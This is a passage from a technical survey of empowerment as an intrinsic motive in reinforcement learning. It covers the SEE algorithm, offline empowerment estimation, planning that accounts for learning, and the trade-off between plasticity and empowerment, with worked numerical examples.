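In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues have the agent practise skills in the places that it currently considers empowering, so that it keeps correcting its estimates there. Their algorithm is called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment", and trains two policies. The skill policy carries out whichever skill the agent has drawn. The other, which they call the potential policy, takes the agent to states where it estimates that it has a lot of control. Training repeats these steps:

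1. The potential policy controls the agent for a fixed number of steps, which is 100 in the main experiments. Call the state it reaches s₀.
2. The agent draws a skill at random and follows it from s₀ for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier trains on pairs of an earlier and a later state, and has to pick out the skill that the agent was following from a batch of skills.
4. The skill policy trains with the classifier's score as its reward, which makes the skills easier to tell apart.
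5. A second network learns the value of each skill, meaning the score that the skill can expect to earn from a given state, with less weight on later steps. The average value of eight random skills is the estimate of empowerment at that state.
6. The potential policy trains with this estimate as its reward.

If V(s₀, z) is the value of skill z when the agent starts it in s₀, and the value network is accurate, then

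$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[V(s_0, z)\big] \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s_0) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0).$$

The first inequality is the variational bound from the classifier, and the second follows from the definition of potential empowerment. SEE therefore aims at potential empowerment but estimates it through the agent's current skills.

Ji and colleagues prove that effective empowerment at a given s₀ never falls from one round to the next if the classifier fits the current skills perfectly and the policy update is exact. Improving the skills with the classifier fixed can only raise the lower bound, and refitting the classifier can only raise it further. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet these conditions.

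Even if they did, the agent could still fail to gain any new control. In the earlier example of a familiar place where 16 skills lead to four outcomes, a perfect classifier gives every skill a reward of 2 bits for what it already does. The classifier has no data on outcomes that no skill reaches, so it can fit its data perfectly whatever it guesses for them. If it guesses evenly across the skills, a skill that tried a new outcome would earn zero, so no skill changes. Effective empowerment then stays at 2 bits forever, which is consistent with the theorem.

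SEE avoids this problem with a reward that is deliberately wrong early in training. The classifier gives each skill a raw score. Subtracting a term that depends on the average over all skills, and is the same whichever skill the agent is following, turns that score into a proper estimate of information. If every skill has a raw score of 5 in some unfamiliar place, the proper reward is zero, because the scores don't distinguish the skills, but the raw reward is 5. Ji and colleagues say the subtracted term has an "anti-exploration" effect. They leave it out for the first 30% of training, phase it in over the next 50%, and apply it in full for the last 20%.

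They compared this schedule with two alternatives in Crafter, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. An agent that received the raw reward throughout unlocked the most achievements, more than nine, but its values no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. One that received the proper reward throughout unlocked far fewer. The schedule gave an intermediate number of achievements and the highest estimate of empowerment. The proper reward measured control correctly, but in Crafter it discouraged the agent from finding more control. The choice of reward made little difference in the simulated robot tasks.

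### What the SEE agents learned

One robot task, AntSoccer, puts a four-legged "ant" and a ball in a closed arena. Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over the ball's position alone. The potential policy learned to walk up to the ball, and the skills then kicked and dribbled it in different directions. In BuilderBench, where a gripper can push three cubes, the potential policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in various directions. The agent received no reward for reaching the ball or the cubes.

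The researchers compared SEE with two open-loop methods, Mohamed and Rezende's from 2015 and the later LatentGCE, which approximates the effect of action sequences with a linear model. Neither method consistently got the ant to approach the ball. When the ant trained with LatentGCE reached the ball, it kicked it into a corner, where the ant has less control over it. On BuilderBench, both methods disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them. The researchers wrote much of the code for the two methods because complete public versions weren't available, so the comparison may understate how well these methods can perform.

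In Crafter, SEE unlocked seven to eight achievements per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method based on intrinsic reward. In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From there, different skills planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy. Some agents surrounded themselves with plants and tables to keep enemies out. An agent trained only to stay alive learned to survive but not to craft, so the crafting was more than a side effect of avoiding death.

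These are substantial results for a drive previously studied mostly in small grids, but the comparison with 5.5 achievements needs some qualification. To train the classifier, the Crafter version of SEE copies the game's state when a skill begins and tries out further skills from the copy. This adds 0.9 simulated steps for every step that the researchers count. It also means this version can't be used directly on a physical robot, because the real world can't be copied. On the published schedule, the subtracted term had reached only 40% of its full weight after a billion steps, so part of the exploratory reward was still in place.

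The researchers also chose which variables empowerment should cover. In Crafter, it covered the 12 numbers that describe the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could gain control over its health by learning to harm itself. The restriction is sensible, but it points the agent towards collecting and making things, which many of the achievements reward. In the ant's arena, the choice of variables almost entirely determined the behaviour. The ant went to the centre of the arena and stayed there when empowerment covered all 42 variables, including its joints, but went to the ball when empowerment covered only the ball's position.

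Of the experiments that removed parts of SEE, the most informative about unlearned control removed the switch between policies, so that the agent always started its skills from the beginning of the episode. The agent still learned meaningful skills there, but the potential policy no longer reached the centre of the arena, and no longer reached the cubes consistently. The value network had to estimate the value of places where the agent had never begun a skill, and its estimates evidently didn't carry over to those places reliably enough to guide the potential policy.

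Another experiment replaced SEE's classifier with a more flexible one. The standard classifier compares the skill with the difference between the network's internal descriptions of the two states, which favours skills that keep moving in one direction. The replacement could use the two states in any way. In the ant's arena, it gave higher estimates of empowerment but less visible control, with the potential policy ending up further from the centre. Control was also weaker in AntSoccer, where the skills moved the ball to 280 of the arena's 576 square metres during training, compared with 539 for standard SEE.

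Ji and colleagues also compared two versions of the information that the classifier estimates. Empowerment proper is conditional on the state where the skill begins. In the ant's arena with all 42 variables, a classifier conditioned on that state overfitted to the starting states, and the potential policy barely moved. Training on pairs of states from anywhere along the path worked better. In Crafter, conditioning on the starting state worked better. With pairs from anywhere along the path, the estimate of empowerment collapsed, although the agent still unlocked many achievements. The researchers had to choose the version that suited each environment, which makes an estimate harder to trust where nobody has checked it against behaviour.

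SEE updates its estimate as the agent learns, but doesn't forecast that learning. Its classifier trains only on recent experience, because old experience describes skills that the agent no longer has. The reward for going to a state measures what the agent's present skills can achieve there, so it leaves out the four bits that the agent would have in Room B after practice. SEE does change where the agent practises. The agent chooses random actions at first, and early on the raw reward also sends its skills into unfamiliar states. If this early exploration takes the agent into Room B often enough, its skills there improve, the estimate rises and the potential policy begins to direct it there. Otherwise, the agent can settle in Room A, like any other agent guided by its present control.

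### Estimating potential empowerment from recordings

If someone else has already explored an environment, an agent can learn from their experience before acting there itself. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, by Ishir Garg and colleagues, estimates potential empowerment from recordings alone. Each recording lists states, actions and next states, and the method needs no information about the goal of the person or program that produced it.

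The classifier used in skill learning doesn't work here, because it has to know which skill the agent was following, and recordings have no skill labels. Garg and colleagues instead make up 50 skills and learn to predict where each would lead. Let x be a state in which the agent might be at a random future time, where the clock runs on with probability γ after each step. Write $M_z(x \mid s, a)$ for the probability that skill z has the agent in x at that time if it takes action a in state s now, and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that this action leads to s′. Then

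$$M_z(x \mid s, a) = (1-\gamma)\,[x = s] + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, M_z(x \mid s'),$$

where [x = s] is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, and the skill chooses the action in s′.

If the clock stops at once, the agent is still in s. Otherwise it moves to a next state s′, and the task is to predict where it will be when the clock stops, starting from s′. A single recorded step is therefore enough to train the prediction for s, because the prediction for s′ covers what happens afterwards. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, the method can learn that A leads to C, even though no recording contains both steps.

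The method then estimates, for a recorded state, how the mutual information between skill and future state would change if one skill chose a different action there, and adjusts the skill in the direction that increases it. A penalty keeps each skill close to the recorded actions, because there is no data to support predictions about other actions. After a million such updates, the mutual information between the 50 skills and future states is the estimate of potential empowerment. With 50 skills, this estimate can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

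Like other methods for continuous worlds, this one adds a little noise so that nearly identical paths don't count as fully distinct. It adds the noise to the skills' actions. Garg and colleagues varied the noise by a factor of 1,000 in one maze and found that the estimate hardly changed. That is reassuring, because the absolute figures in other methods can depend heavily on noise.

They then mapped the estimates. In a maze, empowerment peaked at the two junctions and was lower in dead ends and corners. In a second maze, which had one-way teleporters leading to random exits, it dropped sharply at the teleporter entrances, where the agent can't influence where it goes next. In the soccer arena, it peaked around the ball. Along a recorded path, empowerment rose as the ant approached the ball, dropped when the ant kicked the ball away, and rose again as the ant caught up and dribbled.

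The researchers adapted four existing estimators to recorded data for comparison. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, another captured the broad pattern but with a lot of noise, and the other two failed, one by giving virtually unbounded values. All of these judgements come from looking at maps, since nobody can calculate the true empowerment in these environments. The maps are better evidence for how places rank than for any particular number of bits.

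A map for a robot arm is harder to interpret. Empowerment rose as the arm grasped a cube, fell while the arm carried it through the air, and rose again as the arm put it down. Garg and colleagues attribute the fall to the gripper having to stay closed to keep control of the cube, which leaves the agent fewer choices. They may be right, but an arm holding a cube can also put it down in many places, and the same fall might appear if most recordings continued similarly from there.

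Another of their experiments shows that this can happen. In one set of soccer recordings, the ant does little near the ball except dribble it. With a moderate penalty for departing from the recorded actions, the map correctly peaks at the ball. With a penalty ten times as large, the map shows low empowerment there, even though the ball offers the same control, because every skill near the ball has to involve dribbling and the method can no longer distinguish the skills. Recordings that contain many kinds of behaviour near the ball allow a much wider range of penalties. In general, the researchers found that the penalty had to lie within a range of about a factor of ten, and someone who didn't know where empowerment ought to be high would have trouble telling which setting was right.

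Of the methods considered here, this one comes closest to estimating control before the agent has learned it. It can give a high score to a place the agent has never visited, based on skills that exist only in the computation. If the recordings show someone typing the code to Room C, these skills might include the right key presses, and the room's score could reflect what lies behind the lock. But the method doesn't estimate how many episodes a particular agent would need to master these skills in the world, so it doesn't measure the control that agent would have after a stated amount of experience. Garg and colleagues also kept the estimate frozen when they used it to guide an agent's exploration.

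### Predicting control where there are no data

No improvement to the estimator can remove its dependence on data. Suppose two hallways match in every recorded step, but the only door that nobody has opened leads to a room with 16 outcomes in one hallway and to a wall in the other. Any method that uses only the recordings gives the same estimate for both hallways, so it must be wrong about at least one. The same holds for an agent that learns from its own experience and has never opened the door.

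The agent therefore has to base its forecast on experience in similar places. An agent that had practised in 100 rooms could record what each looked like on the first visit and how much control it had there after 1,400 episodes. A network trained on these pairs would directly predict how much control the agent would have in a room after learning. If the agent had often mastered rooms full of levers but had never got past a keypad, the network could rank Room B above Room C from the doorway, even though the agent can do little in either at first.

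None of the methods in this section trains such a predictor. Collecting the 100 examples would take 140,000 episodes, and each example would describe the agent as it was when it practised. If the agent had since become a faster learner, the early examples would underestimate what it could now achieve. The predictor would also have the same problem as in the two hallways, because a keypad with the code written on the back would look like all the keypads the agent had failed to learn before.

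## How planning changes when learning is part of the plan

Even if the agent could predict perfectly what it would learn by practising in Room B, it would still have to plan whether to go there. It gives up some control while it practises, may not last long enough to use what it learns, and may be unable to go back if practice fails. An ordinary planner predicts how the agent's actions will change the world, but here the planner must also predict how experience will change the agent's own abilities.

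### Empowerment in the Bellman equation

Most planning in reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows. With empowerment as the reward, it is

$$V(s) = \mathcal{E}(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),$$

where T gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. If $\mathcal{E}$ is potential empowerment, each state's score is a fixed number, and any standard planning method can solve the equation.

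Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, distinguish this approach from one in which the agent's own behaviour has to carry the information. Without an external reward, the second approach gives

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi, q}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(a \mid s', s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

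where π is the policy and q guesses which action the agent took from the states before and after it. A single policy must now make its actions recognisable from their effects and also lead to states where it can continue to do so.

Leibfried and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution for the values, even though the best guess and the best policy depend on each other. For any fixed policy and guess, discounting ensures that repeated updates converge to a single set of values. For each update, they find the best policy and guess by optimizing each in turn, much as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does.

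Neither equation can represent practice, because s describes only the world. Room B is the same state on the agent's first visit and after 1,400 episodes, so a planner must assign it the same amount of control both times. That amount is four bits if the planner counts potential empowerment and one bit if it counts the agent's present skills.

### Planning with beliefs

Part of the solution is to include what the agent has experienced in the state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which each state combines the world's state s with the history h of everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward. The agent starts with a probability for each world it might be in and updates these probabilities as the history grows. The value of a state is then

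$$V(s, h) = \max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s', h') \mid h\big],$$

where r is the reward and h′ is the history with the latest step added. The best policy has to plan through its own learning, since V(s′, h′) depends on what the agent will know by then.

In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a certain reward of 21, or take a penalty of 5 to crawl to a nearby bush, which has better food in 10% of cases. If future rewards carry enough weight, the trip is worthwhile, because the caterpillar can stay if it finds better food and return to the weed for good if it doesn't. Otherwise, the best plan is to eat the weed without ever learning what the bush has.

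Many common algorithms leave out this reasoning. Lidayan and colleagues model them as "certainty-equivalent", meaning that at each step they choose the policy that looks best under their current beliefs, as if those beliefs would never change. Such an algorithm undervalues the bush because it doesn't account for the caterpillar changing its plan after finding the bush empty. A planner that rates Room B at one bit forever makes a similar mistake about skills.

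The value of a state can be split into two parts. The value of information is how much the agent's history improves its prospects from that state, and the value of opportunity is what the state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Watching television all evening can add a lot to the history but nothing to the value of information, if what the agent saw doesn't improve its prospects.

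They interpret empowerment as a rough signal of both parts. In the form H(A | s) − H(A | s, s′), the first term rewards the agent for trying varied actions, and the second penalises places where its actions have no predictable effect, such as under lava. They suggest this combination could suit lifelong learning in open-ended worlds. But varied actions don't necessarily teach the agent anything, as the example of the agent that stays in Room A shows.

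### Learning within the horizon

If a policy can depend on the history, maximising over policies already counts some learning. For example, suppose a panel has two buttons, each of which lights one of two lamps and turns off the other. The agent doesn't know which button lights which lamp and thinks both wirings are equally likely. With one press, it has zero bits of control under its own beliefs, because either button is equally likely to light either lamp. With two presses, an agent that chooses both in advance still has zero bits, but one that remembers the result of the first press has one bit, because that result reveals the wiring and the agent can then light whichever lamp it wants.

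The same reasoning applies to the lock on Room C. If the horizon leaves time to use the room after opening it, the maximum under the agent's beliefs equals the control the agent would have in the room after learning the code, because it can learn the code just by trying codes and remembering the results.

Suppose the agent in Room B knows how every lever works but still has to practise the movements. A maximum over all policies gives four bits at once, because one of those policies makes every movement perfectly at the first attempt. But the agent's own learning algorithm might need 1,400 episodes to find that policy, or never find it.

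The maximum also leaves out forgetting, because the planner works with a complete history. This assumes lifelong memory and the ability to retain useful skills while learning and relearning, both of which *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists among the requirements for agents that never stop learning.

To include these limits, the state must also contain the agent's skills σ:

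$$V(s, h, \sigma) = \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s; \sigma) + \gamma \max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(s', h', \sigma') \mid h\big].$$

Here σ′ is the agent's skills after the learning rule has updated them with the latest experience, including any loss from forgetting. The action a now changes both where the agent is and what it practises. If the skills are stored in a neural network, σ can contain millions of numbers, so exact planning is infeasible. A practical planner would need a summary of σ, such as how many outcomes the agent has mastered in each room.

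### When practice pays

A simplified version of the hallway shows what such a planner would calculate. Room A gives two bits of control per period. Room B gives one bit per period for three periods of practice, then four bits per period. The table shows the total for an agent that stays in one room.

| Periods | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |
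| 10 | 20 | 31 |

Room B wins from five periods on. If there is no fixed end but each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the totals are

$$V_A = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_B = \frac{(1-\gamma^3) + 4\gamma^3}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1 + 3\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}.$$

Room B is better when γ³ exceeds 1/3, so γ must be above about 0.69. A discount factor can also represent the risk that everything ends, and a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a 10% chance of that in each period.

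At a γ of 0.9, planners value the rooms very differently depending on which kinds of control they count. The values in the last row apply if the agent can try 1,000 of Room C's million codes in each period.

| Control that the planner counts | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Effective empowerment with present skills | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Effective empowerment as skills change | 20 | 31.9 | 0.7 |

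Planning far ahead does not correct the first two rows. A longer horizon only multiplies whatever the planner already assumes about the agent's abilities.

Practice can also fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays at one bit in Room B permanently. The value of Room B becomes (1 + 3pγ³)/(1 − γ), so Room B beats Room A when pγ³ exceeds 1/3. When γ is 0.9, p must exceed about 0.46.

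If the agent can return to Room A after a failure, it falls back to two bits instead of one. Room B is then better when γ³(1 + 2p) exceeds 1, which at the same γ only requires p to be above about 0.19. If p is between 0.19 and the earlier threshold, Room B is better only if the agent can return. The option to return is also why the caterpillar's trip can be worthwhile.

### Planners that anticipate future control

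Some plans need little foresight. Salge and colleagues put an agent in a block world with flowing lava, where it moved at each step to the neighbouring state with the highest 15-step empowerment. It built a bridge across the lava, although it never planned more than one step ahead. Each step towards the bridge seems to have raised its empowerment a little, so choosing the best next state was enough. The same rule fails at the door of Room B if empowerment reflects only the agent's present skills, because the first step lowers it.

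It also fails when the gain lies beyond the horizon. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi in a five-by-five grid. Empowerment was higher where a passenger was waiting, and in cells up to two steps away, because picking up the passenger gives the taxi a new way to affect the world. The passenger made no difference to empowerment in cells further away. The researchers note that empowerment typically detects such "gateways" only when they are within the horizon.

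In *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, Anthony (2017) added a second, "soft" horizon so that an agent could anticipate how much control it would have after acting. The agent extends each sequence of n actions with every possible sequence of m further actions and calculates the capacity from these longer sequences to the final states. It then favours the n-action sequences whose extensions contribute most to that capacity.

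The result can depend heavily on the second horizon, m. In one test, a gambler bets any part of a balance, wins with probability 0.4, and aims to reach 16. Anthony made the target attractive by letting every bet beyond it succeed, which gives the gambler complete control there. With m set to 2, the method chose an optimal bet for 9 of the 15 possible balances. With m set to 3, it reproduced "bold play", which mathematicians had already proved optimal. Because Anthony gave the agent an explicit model of the world, the method anticipates that the agent will reach better positions, but not that it will become more skilled.

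Another approach scores a plan by how much it increases what the agent can do. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds on work by Ringstrom, who used empowerment to justify an agent's choice of goals. The agent first works out how to achieve a distant goal, then values the plan by its "empowerment gain", which is the agent's empowerment after the plan minus its empowerment before. For a key, this means subtracting a map of the agent's empowerment without the key from a map with it, which shows how much difference the key makes at each location.

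The same subtraction gives the gain from a key, which changes what is possible in the environment, and the gain from practice, which changes what the agent can do. Measured by effective empowerment, practice in Room B gains the agent three bits. A planner must also count the control the agent already has and what it gives up while practicing, both of which are included in the totals above.

Jung and colleagues came closer to planning with learning. Their agent began with no knowledge of how a pendulum moves and learned a model from its own experience. Before each action, it predicted the possible next states, estimated their empowerment with the model, and raised the scores of those it was unsure about:

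$$\tilde{\mathcal{E}} = \mathcal{E} + u\,(\mathcal{E}_{\max} - \mathcal{E}),$$

where u runs from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least certain. With 125 possible action sequences, the maximum was about 7 bits, so a state with an estimate of 2 bits and a u of 0.5 would score 4.5.

The empowerment agent learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it within three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard algorithm that explores by treating unvisited states as highly rewarding, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely the researchers divided the state space. The comparison favours the empowerment agent, because RMAX also had to discover the goal and used a grid that couldn't generalise between cells. RMAX eventually performed somewhat better on the task it was optimising.

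This agent learned about its world and used its ignorance as a reason to explore. But it had no skills to practise, because it could apply any push from the start and only had to learn what each push did. Its bonus, like the one Strouse and colleagues used, doesn't predict how much control a place will offer.

### Preparing without end

An agent that plans to learn may never stop preparing. Suppose it always chooses the option that will give it the most control three periods from now, and postpones that deadline each time it decides. If there is always another room where three more periods of practice would help, it will keep practising and never have the control it was working towards. Fixing the deadline or counting control in every period, as in the totals above, means that delay lowers the agent's score.

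Neither remedy makes the agent use its control for anything. An agent rewarded only for empowerment has reached its aim when it has many options, like the hiker who stays on the peak. It needs a task to give it a reason to choose one of them.

*Goal-Directed Empowerment*, by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, combines empowerment with a goal by counting only mixtures of action sequences that are good enough, on average, for reaching the goal. A parameter μ sets how much the goal matters. In one grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where the agent would have few options. The agent stopped at the entrance when μ was 0.03, stopped one cell inside at 0.04, and went through at 0.17. So a goal with too little weight doesn't help, and the right weight depends on the map.

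Lidayan and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding that weight. They give the agent a bonus of γφ(h′) − φ(h), where φ scores the agent's history, never falls, and has an upper limit. One such score is the highest control the agent has achieved so far. Once φ stops rising, the bonus is the same whatever the agent does, so it no longer affects the choice between policies. They prove that, after enough training, any policy that maximises the combined reward is also nearly the best for the task.

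Their experiments illustrate the difference. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, agents given a bonus for distance from the bottom avoided the goal to keep collecting it. When the researchers based the bonus on the greatest distance so far, the agents learned to reach the goal sooner. In another task, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. A bonus based on the number of different levers tried encouraged exploration and then faded, while a bonus for varied behaviour kept drawing the agent away from the rewarding lever. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the bonus takes to fade, though, and it requires a real task reward.

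### Overconfident forecasts

A planner that compares many forecasts and picks the highest will tend to pick an overestimate. Suppose the agent puts the chance of success in Room B at 0.6 when it is really 0.3, and can't leave once it enters. With γ = 0.9, it expects a total of 23.1 bits, more than the 20 in Room A, but the true figure is 16.6.

The pendulum agent's model shows one way such errors arise. To predict several steps ahead, it treated the average of each prediction as certain when making the next. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the uncertainty. Outcomes then seem easier to tell apart than they are, which inflates the estimate of control. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible over three to five steps, but a forecast of learning might cover hundreds of episodes.

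The usual remedy is to carry the uncertainty through the whole forecast, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* lists a world model that represents its own uncertainty as a requirement. The agent can also record how much control it expected from each period of practice and how much it got, then use the difference to correct later forecasts. Being able to leave Room B helps even if the forecast doesn't improve. If the agent that overestimated its chances can return to Room A after failing, its true total is 21.7 bits, so entering Room B was still the better choice.

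### Irreversible choices made before learning

If the door to Room B locks behind the agent, the agent has to decide whether to enter when it knows least about whether practice will work. Forgetting can have the same effect as a lock. Suppose the agent's empowerment in Room A falls from two bits to one while it practises in Room B. If practice fails, the agent can walk back, but it will have only one bit in either room, so the required chance of success again rises from 0.19 to 0.46.

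An agent that is unsure whether practice would succeed can wait to find out more, but waiting is not always better. Suppose the door locks, γ is 0.9, and the agent can spend one period in the hallway, with no control, to learn for certain whether practice would succeed. If the chance of success is 0.5, going straight in is worth 20.9 bits and finding out first is worth 23.3, so the agent should wait. If the chance is 0.9, going straight in is worth 29.7 bits and finding out first is worth 27.6, so it should not.

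Empowerment can lead an agent to delay choosing between goals without a special rule. Catenacci Volpi and Polani gave an agent two possible goals, one behind cells with a penalty and the other behind cells where it often slipped. At each of two settings of μ, the agent went up the middle of the map, where it could still reach both goals, and turned only when it had to. It then crossed the slippery cells at the higher μ, and took the penalty to keep control at the lower one.

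The researchers also tested whether keeping options open helps when the goal changes. An agent took either the shortest route through a tunnel or a longer route through open ground, and after five to eight steps the goal moved to a random place. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent on the open route did no worse after the change than the agent in the tunnel, and perhaps slightly better. But the researchers counted only the steps after the change, so the result leaves out the time already lost on the longer route. Both agents knew the map, so neither used the delay to learn.

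### Plans that change as skills change

Scores based on present skills change whenever the agent learns. The agent may then choose to practise somewhere else, which changes its skills again. The fixed point that Leibfried and colleagues found doesn't rule out this cycle, because their equation assumes a fixed world and an agent that can carry out any policy.

Planning can fail to converge even without learning. Catenacci Volpi and Polani first tried to make goal-directed empowerment consistent with the policy it produced by calculating each from the other in turn, but the results oscillated. They solved this by fixing the value of reaching the goal and calculating the policy from it once. Gregor and colleagues alternated between training the policy and updating the reward, and the SEE algorithm has separate policies for finding control and using it. These methods slow or separate the changes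 in policy and reward, but don't predict them.

A planner that tracks the agent's progress is less likely to switch rooms partway through practice. With γ = 0.9 and the option to leave after a failure, the agent should start practising in Room B only if the chance of success is above 0.19. It should continue after one period of practice if the chance is above 0.12, and after two periods if it is above 0.06, because less practice remains before the possible reward. If a slow start lowers its estimate from 0.3 to 0.15, it should still continue. A planner that leaves progress out of the state would apply the original threshold and send the agent back to Room A, wasting the practice already done.

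## Whether staying able to learn costs control

An agent gains control in Room B only if what happens there changes what it does. If it ignored the effects of the levers, it would still have one bit of control after 1,400 episodes. To gain control later, an agent therefore has to let its surroundings influence it now. Abel and colleagues call this responsiveness "plasticity", measure it in bits, and prove that it can compete with empowerment.

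### One measure in two directions

Plasticity is empowerment in reverse, meaning how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. Abel and colleagues define both with directed information. For an agent λ in an environment e, with actions in steps a to b and observations in steps c to d,

$$\mathfrak{E}(\lambda,e) = I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d}), \qquad \mathfrak{P}(\lambda,e) = I(O_{c:d} \to A_{a:b}).$$

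Their version of directed information lets the two windows start and end at any step, and conditions on what happened before them. An agent that fixes all its actions in advance has zero plasticity.

Formally, an agent is a rule that turns the history so far into an action, and an environment is a rule that turns that history into an observation. Swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns one into the other, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, and Bob is as plastic as Alice is empowered. An agent therefore has no empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to it, however skilled the agent is.

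The conservation law for directed information extends to these windows:

$$\mathfrak{E}(\lambda,e) + \mathfrak{P}(\lambda,e) = I(A_{a:b};\, O_{c:d} \mid A_{1:a-1}, O_{1:c-1}).$$

The right-hand side is all the information that the actions and observations share, given what came before. It can't exceed what either the actions or the observations could carry on their own, which gives the paper's main result, Theorem 4.8. For any agent and environment that exchange symbols from a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a finite set of observations $\mathcal{O}$, each with at least two members, and for any pair of windows,

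$$\mathfrak{E}(\lambda,e) + \mathfrak{P}(\lambda,e) \le m, \qquad m = \min\{(b-a)\log|\mathcal{O}|,\; (d-c)\log|\mathcal{A}|\}.$$

The printed formula for m needs a correction. The windows include both end points, so for one action and one observation it gives a limit of zero, although such an exchange can carry a bit. It also pairs the length of each window with the wrong set of symbols. The argument in the proof supports

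$$m = \min\{N_A \log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\; N_O \log_2|\mathcal{O}|\},$$

where N_A and N_O are the numbers of actions and observations in the windows. Abel and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions about the windows and the sets of symbols, some agent has a plasticity of m and therefore no empowerment, and another has an empowerment of m and therefore no plasticity. Their example of the first is an agent that copies whatever symbol a random environment sends.

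### A switch and a lamp

Suppose an agent sets a switch up or down, sees whether a lamp is on or off, then does both again. The two actions together carry at most two bits, as do the two observations, so m is two bits. In the table, a "copying" agent chooses its first setting by coin toss and its second according to what it first saw the lamp do.

| What the lamp does | What the agent does | Empowerment | Plasticity |
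|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the switch both times | Tosses a coin for each setting | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Lights at random both times | Copies | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Lights at random, then follows the second setting | Copies | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Lights at random, then shows the first setting | Copies | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Plasticity can't exceed one bit here because the second observation comes too late to affect either action. The last row reaches the two-bit limit with equal amounts of plasticity and empowerment.

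In the third row, the switch fully controls the second lamp, yet the agent has no empowerment. Anyone who has seen the first lamp can predict the second, so the agent's action adds no information. If the agent tossed a coin for the second setting as well, it would have one bit of empowerment and no plasticity. If it copied the first lamp nine times in ten and did the opposite otherwise, it would have 0.53 bits of plasticity and 0.47 bits of empowerment. With this lamp, any gain in plasticity reduces empowerment by the same amount.

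But the agent gives up only the influence its own behaviour exerts. The environment allows one bit of control whether or not the agent copies. Theorem 4.8 is about a particular agent, so it limits something close to effective empowerment, not potential empowerment.

Many tasks are also far from the limit. Over ten steps, an agent with five actions can convey up to 23.2 bits through its choices. If it uses those choices to select among the 16 outcomes in Room B, and the room responds deterministically, four bits flow from its actions to its observations. As long as the observations can carry as much information as the actions, the theorem allows up to 19.2 bits of plasticity. Control also often depends on reacting to observations. In the "dangerous" grid world of Gregor and colleagues, an agent with zero plasticity would have to commit to its moves in advance and would keep ending up in the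 corner.

### Learning first and controlling later

The theorem compares flows over the same pair of windows, so it allows an agent to be plastic first and empowered later. Suppose the lamp lights at random for ten rounds and then follows the switch for ten. An agent that copies the lamp's previous state in the first ten rounds and tosses coins in the last ten has nine bits of plasticity in the first half and ten bits of empowerment in the second. Abel and colleagues write that agents may "oscillate between phases" of high plasticity and high empowerment. The agent still has to divide its time, since it can't spend the same round entirely on both.

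In a talk that Hadi (2026) reports on in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Abel called the result a dilemma, not a trade-off that applies everywhere. An agent with little plasticity and little empowerment, such as an unskilled agent in Room B, can increase both. The two conflict only near the limit.

Abel also described two small experiments with a pair of slot machines. In the first, a learning agent became less plastic as it chose more often at random, and a fully random agent had no plasticity. The psychologist Alison Gopnik found this counterintuitive, because random choice is a common way to explore. Abel replied that effective exploration needs empowerment, to bring about varied outcomes, and then plasticity, to respond to them. In the second experiment, agents that started with optimistic estimates of the machines had more empowerment, because pessimistic ones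 stuck to a single machine. Gopnik also pointed out that many animals are plastic and fairly powerless when young, and become less plastic and more powerful as adults. This pattern is consistent with the theorem, but so are many others, because the theorem only sets an upper limit.

Abel and colleagues give an example in which control gets in the way of learning. A mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, a coin toss determines the light and the lever does nothing. The mouse's control increases with each room to the right, and in the last room it controls the light completely. If the coin's bias slowly drifts, a mouse that stays in the last room can never find out, because the light there depends only on its own actions. But the mouse is still able to learn, because it can walk left and watch the coin for a while.

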